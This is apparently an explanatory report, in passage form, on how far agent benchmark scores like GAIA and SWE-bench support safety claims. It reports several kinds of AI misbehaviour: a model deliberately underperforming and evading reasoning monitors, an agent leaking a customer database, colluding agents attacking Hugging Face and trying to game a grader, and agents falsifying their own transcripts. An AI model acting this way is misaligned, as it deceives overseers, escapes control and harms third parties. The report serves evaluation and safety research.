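These studies used single questions with a fixed list of answers, while agents on GAIA or SWE-bench have many more ways to be wrong. The 51 Verified tasks that none of the top ten entries solved are some evidence of shared failures on SWE-bench too, since independent failures at those entries' error rates would have produced no such tasks. Some of those tasks are probably very hard or have faulty tests, so the number doesn't measure shared misunderstandings alone. Many multi-agent scaffolds use one model in every role, so their agents' failures probably overlap more than those of models from different companies.

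A checker is more useful if it has information the worker lacked. If it runs the program or opens the original accounts, it can catch a mistake that it would have made itself had it read only the worker's summary. Developers can measure how much a checker helps by testing it on the worker's own past mistakes. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot, so a 10% miss rate on them is weak evidence of how often the checker would miss mistakes that both agents tend to make.

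## Safety claims: which inferences from a score hold

GAIA and SWE-bench measure only whether an agent completes their tasks, so a developer could correct the answer key, rule out leaked answers, repeat every run and still draw a false conclusion about safety. People use the scores to argue that a low-scoring system can't do serious harm, that a high-scoring one is fit to release, or that a group of tested agents will behave as well as its members. Each argument depends on premises that the benchmarks don't test.

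### "It scores low, so it cannot do the dangerous thing"

OpenAI has used SWE-bench to assess risk under its Preparedness Framework, a plan first published in December 2023 for tracking dangerous abilities in its models and deciding how to respond. In August 2024, the framework included a category for model autonomy. OpenAI called the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided a key part of that category's Medium risk level, and SWE-bench was one of several tests it used to track that level. A low score would have been some evidence that a model had not reached Medium risk.

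That inference needs four premises:

1. The dangerous activity requires an ability that the benchmark tests.
2. The evaluators got close to the model's best performance.
3. The grader did not reject correct work.
4. The model did not fail on purpose.

The best defence of the argument is that the benchmark doesn't have to closely resemble the dangerous activity. If running a long software project requires fixing small bugs, a model that can't fix small bugs can't run the project. In 2023, Claude 2 failed 94% of SWE-bench tasks even when given little more than the code that needed changing, which made it hard to believe that it could maintain a large system by itself. The argument is strongest in cases like this, where a model fails by a wide margin on tasks much easier than the dangerous one.

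OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified largely to protect the third premise. Its reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they examined for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One test required a warning to use the exact words that a project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent never saw. A test like this understates what an agent can do, so it can make a dangerous model look harmless in a risk assessment, just as it makes a good tool look worse than it is in a product comparison.

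A weak scaffold has the same effect. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval program to 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. These errors compound. Suppose a model could solve 50% of the tasks in the best possible scaffold but solves only 25% in the evaluators' scaffold, and the grader rejects a fifth of the correct solutions. The reported score is then 20%. If the evaluators treat anything below 30% as safe, they will clear a model whose real ability is well above their limit. OpenAI's framework called for evaluations before, during and after training because other people may later build better scaffolds for the same model.

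A single-attempt score can also understate what a persistent attacker could do. If an agent has a 3% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or 95%. An attacker can often tell which attempt worked, because a successful break-in gives them access.

The first premise is the weakest, because more effort can improve elicitation and grading but can't make a benchmark measure a different ability. OpenAI acknowledged that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of the Medium autonomy level. For cybersecurity, OpenAI now defines the framework's Critical level by the dangerous act. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack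 on such targets when given only a general goal. A SWE-bench agent, by contrast, starts with a description of a bug that someone else has found. Other harms, such as fraud by email, may require no code repair.

The fourth premise has become harder to defend as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes tests in which Astra deliberately did badly on evaluations without being caught by the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI designed the tests to push Astra to evade detection, so they show that it can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted. Even so, a low score and innocent-looking reasoning are no longer enough to establish that a model can't do something.

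The argument also needs a low score, and leading models no longer have one. Claude Mythos 5's reported 95.5% on Verified is not evidence of inability. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, and by August it listed biological, chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement abilities as the framework's concerns. That month, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It therefore tightened its internal controls before it had concluded that the model met the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model lacks a capability, and a single low benchmark score would rarely be enough to meet it.

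### "It scores high, so it is safe to deploy"

Many harms result from mistakes, which is the best reason to think a more capable agent will be safer. A coding agent that writes fewer faulty patches breaks fewer programs. SWE-bench's regression tests check for one kind of side effect, damage to features that used to work. Capability and safety can also improve together. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against what its developers or users intended) as the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

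A high score, however, supports a claim of general safety only if the grader detects harm, the tasks give the agent opportunities to cause it, and the agent behaves the same way in real use. Neither benchmark meets the first condition. The agent that copied a customer database to a public folder while repairing billing software still passed, and so would one that logged in to a server with a password it found in an old settings file. If the evaluators had cut off the network, the login would have failed, but the score still wouldn't reflect the attempt.

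The tasks also include no requests that an agent should refuse. Every GAIA question calls for an answer and every SWE-bench issue calls for a patch, so an agent that would help anyone commit fraud can score as well as one that would refuse.

OpenAI tests for these problems separately. Some of its evaluations give the agent sensitive or harmful requests and grade the actions it takes, not just its final response. Others test for unauthorised transactions, lost data, excessive access and attempts to get around controls. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests, which OpenAI attributes to changes in the training data and in how the model's behaviour was graded during training. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Astra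 is the more capable model, but no capability score could have shown that it was safer by some measures and riskier by others.

Even a very high score on a dedicated safety test can leave a substantial risk. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in one of OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23%. If attackers made 1,000 independent attempts of similar difficulty, about two would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success would be 88%. For attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules over several messages, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, the safety equivalent of pass^k, under which the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attacks. OpenAI adds that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, partly because models can sometimes detect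 that they are being tested.

Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that developers can present gains in capability as gains in safety, which they called "safetywashing". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites their finding that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with scores for general capability. New models are usually more capable than earlier ones, so if a safety score follows capability, it will usually rise with each release even when the developer has done no extra safety work.

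Such an improvement can still be valuable despite the correlation. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whatever caused the change. The objection is stronger against the claim that safety work caused the improvement. A developer could test that claim by comparing equally capable models with and without the work. The objection is also strong against extending the result to harms that become easier as capability grows, such as cyberattacks. Presenting a GAIA or SWE-bench score as evidence of safety is a cruder form of the same mistake, because neither benchmark is meant to measure safety.

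### Do scaffold effects carry over to safety tests?

Scaffolds can change capability scores a lot, so they might also change safety scores. Gringras tested this with six models on four sets of questions, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the choice between answering and refusing. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a single-agent loop with simple tools, a scaffold in which a critic reviewed the first answer, and map-reduce, which split each question into parts for separate workers and then combined their answers. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after excluding empty and faulty records.

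On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in the loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had defined as negligible before collecting the data. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below the direct answers.

Part of that drop may come from a change in the question rather than in the model's behaviour. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce workers almost never saw the answer options. Gringras therefore ran a second experiment, in which five models answered matched questions with and without options:

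| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps between formats reflect the grading as well as the format. When the format stayed the same, a scaffold that showed the whole question to three workers made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

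These results are evidence against assuming that findings about capability also hold for safety. In Starace's experiment, the planner-actor-rater scaffold scored about 8 points higher than the single loop on GAIA's Level 2 questions, averaged over five models. In Gringras's experiment, adding a critic lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The two multi-agent scaffolds were different, and Starace's also had different tools from the single loop. Still, the fact that a scaffold raised a GAIA score is not, by itself, a good basis for predicting a similar change in safety.

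Scaffolds can change individual models' behaviour even though the average effects are small. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average over all models barely moved. The effect also depends on how map-reduce is implemented. With one model and 50 questions about bias, Gringras's version scored 28 points lower than a direct answer. A version built with LangChain, a widely used agent toolkit, let its workers see the original question and scored only 4 points lower.

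A model's safety score can rise even as it complies with dangerous requests more often. The refusal test has 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 125 unsafe ones that it should refuse, so a model that answered everything would score 75%. The average for direct answers was 74.5%. Map-reduce raised the overall score on this test by 8.4 points, but Llama 4's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Gringras advises against basing release decisions on a single combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, where 1 would mean perfectly reliable.

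The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that can act on the outside world. The single-agent loop had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool that could search only the text of the prompt, and only about a quarter of its runs used any of them. Gringras did not test whether scaffolds change the risk of cyberattacks or deliberate deception. Gringras cites other research that found larger effects. In one study of 750 tasks for agents acting in a physical setting, agent architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

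### "Each agent passed, so the group is safe"

If agents have no contact with one another, evaluators can infer something about many of them from a result for one. A thousand isolated copies can do only what one copy could do in a thousand separate runs. The number of agents still matters, because rare failures add up. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful, the chance that at least one of 1,200 will do so is about 70%. But an evaluator can calculate that risk from tests of single agents, provided the agents are isolated and the tests resemble their work.

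METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a failure of isolation at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts GAIA. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the cybersecurity benchmark's grader worked.

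The benchmark scores would not have shown this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and some gathered information for the others at the risk of ruining their own attempts. The results would show such an agent only as a failure, although it had helped the group. A pass would have been just as uninformative, because the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted those answers. The agents kept looking for a way to deceive the grader because they wrongly expected it to check their methods.

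Being in a group also changed what individual agents did. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack soon joined it, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to one coordinating agent. These figures cover only the small share of running agents that had found the board, so they don't show how likely an agent is to join such a group.

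The incident isn't a clear counterexample to the inference, because nobody had shown that each agent was safe alone. The agents that started the exchange were already looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which may explain why these agents followed one another's requests.

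The incident does show that a test of one agent leaves out interactions between agents, such as one agent sending another a stolen password, giving it orders as a self-appointed coordinator or appealing to it to sacrifice its own task. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although the group had not found a general way to fool the grader by 13 July. The group's extra ability also weakens the first inference, because a thousand agents working together may be able to do something that one agent can't.

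Gringras provides a smaller and more controlled example. When a second copy of GPT-5.2 reviewed the first copy's answers, the score on the bias questions fell by 11.9 points. Too much caution may explain some of the drop, because the test marks "unknown" as wrong when the passage answers the question. In a follow-up experiment that prompted models to look for bias, most of the lost points came from questions the passage answered. Even so, the pair did worse than one copy on a test of bias, which the critic was supposed to catch.

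A high GAIA or SWE-bench score for a multi-agent scaffold shows that its agents can complete tasks in the roles the developer designed, working on one task at a time. Neither benchmark tests what those agents would do if they found agents from another task, or if one of them started giving orders to the rest.

### How errors in a score affect each claim

An error in one direction can weaken one safety claim and strengthen another.

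| Error | Effect on the score | Claim it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model or agent has seen the answers | Raises it | "It scores high, so it will do this work well enough to be safe" |
| Narrow tests: the grader rejects correct work | Lowers it | "It scores low, so it cannot do the dangerous thing" |
| Weak scaffold: poor tools, prompts or limits | Lowers it | "It scores low, so it cannot do the dangerous thing" |
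| Lenient tests: the grader accepts faulty work | Raises it | "It scores high, so its work will not cause damage" |

Contamination and lenient tests also weaken the claim that a group of agents is safe because each agent passed, since an agent can pass because it had already seen the answer or because the tests accepted a wrong one. But the claim still wouldn't follow if all four errors were corrected, because none of them concerns how agents affect one another.

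A low score is stronger evidence that a model can't do the tasks if the test's errors tend to raise scores. If a model had seen the answers, faced a lenient grader and still solved only 2% of the tasks, it probably couldn't do much better without that help. Similarly, narrow tests and weak scaffolds are less of a problem when the claim is that an agent can do a kind of work.

### What a score supports, and what other claims need

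A GAIA or SWE-bench score directly supports a claim about a particular agent: this model, in this scaffold and on this budget, passed this share of these tasks. If someone has also checked the grading and looked for leaked answers, the score shows that the agent can do at least some work of this kind. A paired comparison with repeated runs can show that one agent does better than another on the same tasks. Claims about safety need further evidence:

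| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can't do a named dangerous task | Tests of that task, or of a skill it clearly requires, with several strong scaffolds and many attempts; a review of failed attempts for wrongly rejected work; checks for deliberate underperformance |
| The agent rarely causes harm in a particular job | A sample of tasks from that job, with the permissions the agent will really have; a definition of harm written in advance; a check of its actions and of the state of the system afterwards |
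| The agent refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones | Both kinds of request, with separate results for each |
| A safety result still holds in a new scaffold | The same safety test in that scaffold, with the same question format and grading |
| A group of agents is safe together | Tests of the whole group at realistic size, including unplanned contact, misleading messages and impossible tasks; attempts to break the barriers between agents |

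All of these claims also need enough trials, because by the 3/*n* rule a short clean record can't rule out rare harm.

Most of this evidence comes from records of what agents did, so evaluators need records that the agents can't change. In the July incident, METR found that about 7% of the agents in its data had falsified some entries in their own transcripts. The cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR's investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. A log that the agents can't alter, with people checking a sample of it, would give firmer evidence.

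After an incident, a developer who claims to have fixed the problem also needs evidence about its cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A normal score on a rerun of the benchmark would not resolve any of these questions, because agents can behave this way without their scores changing.
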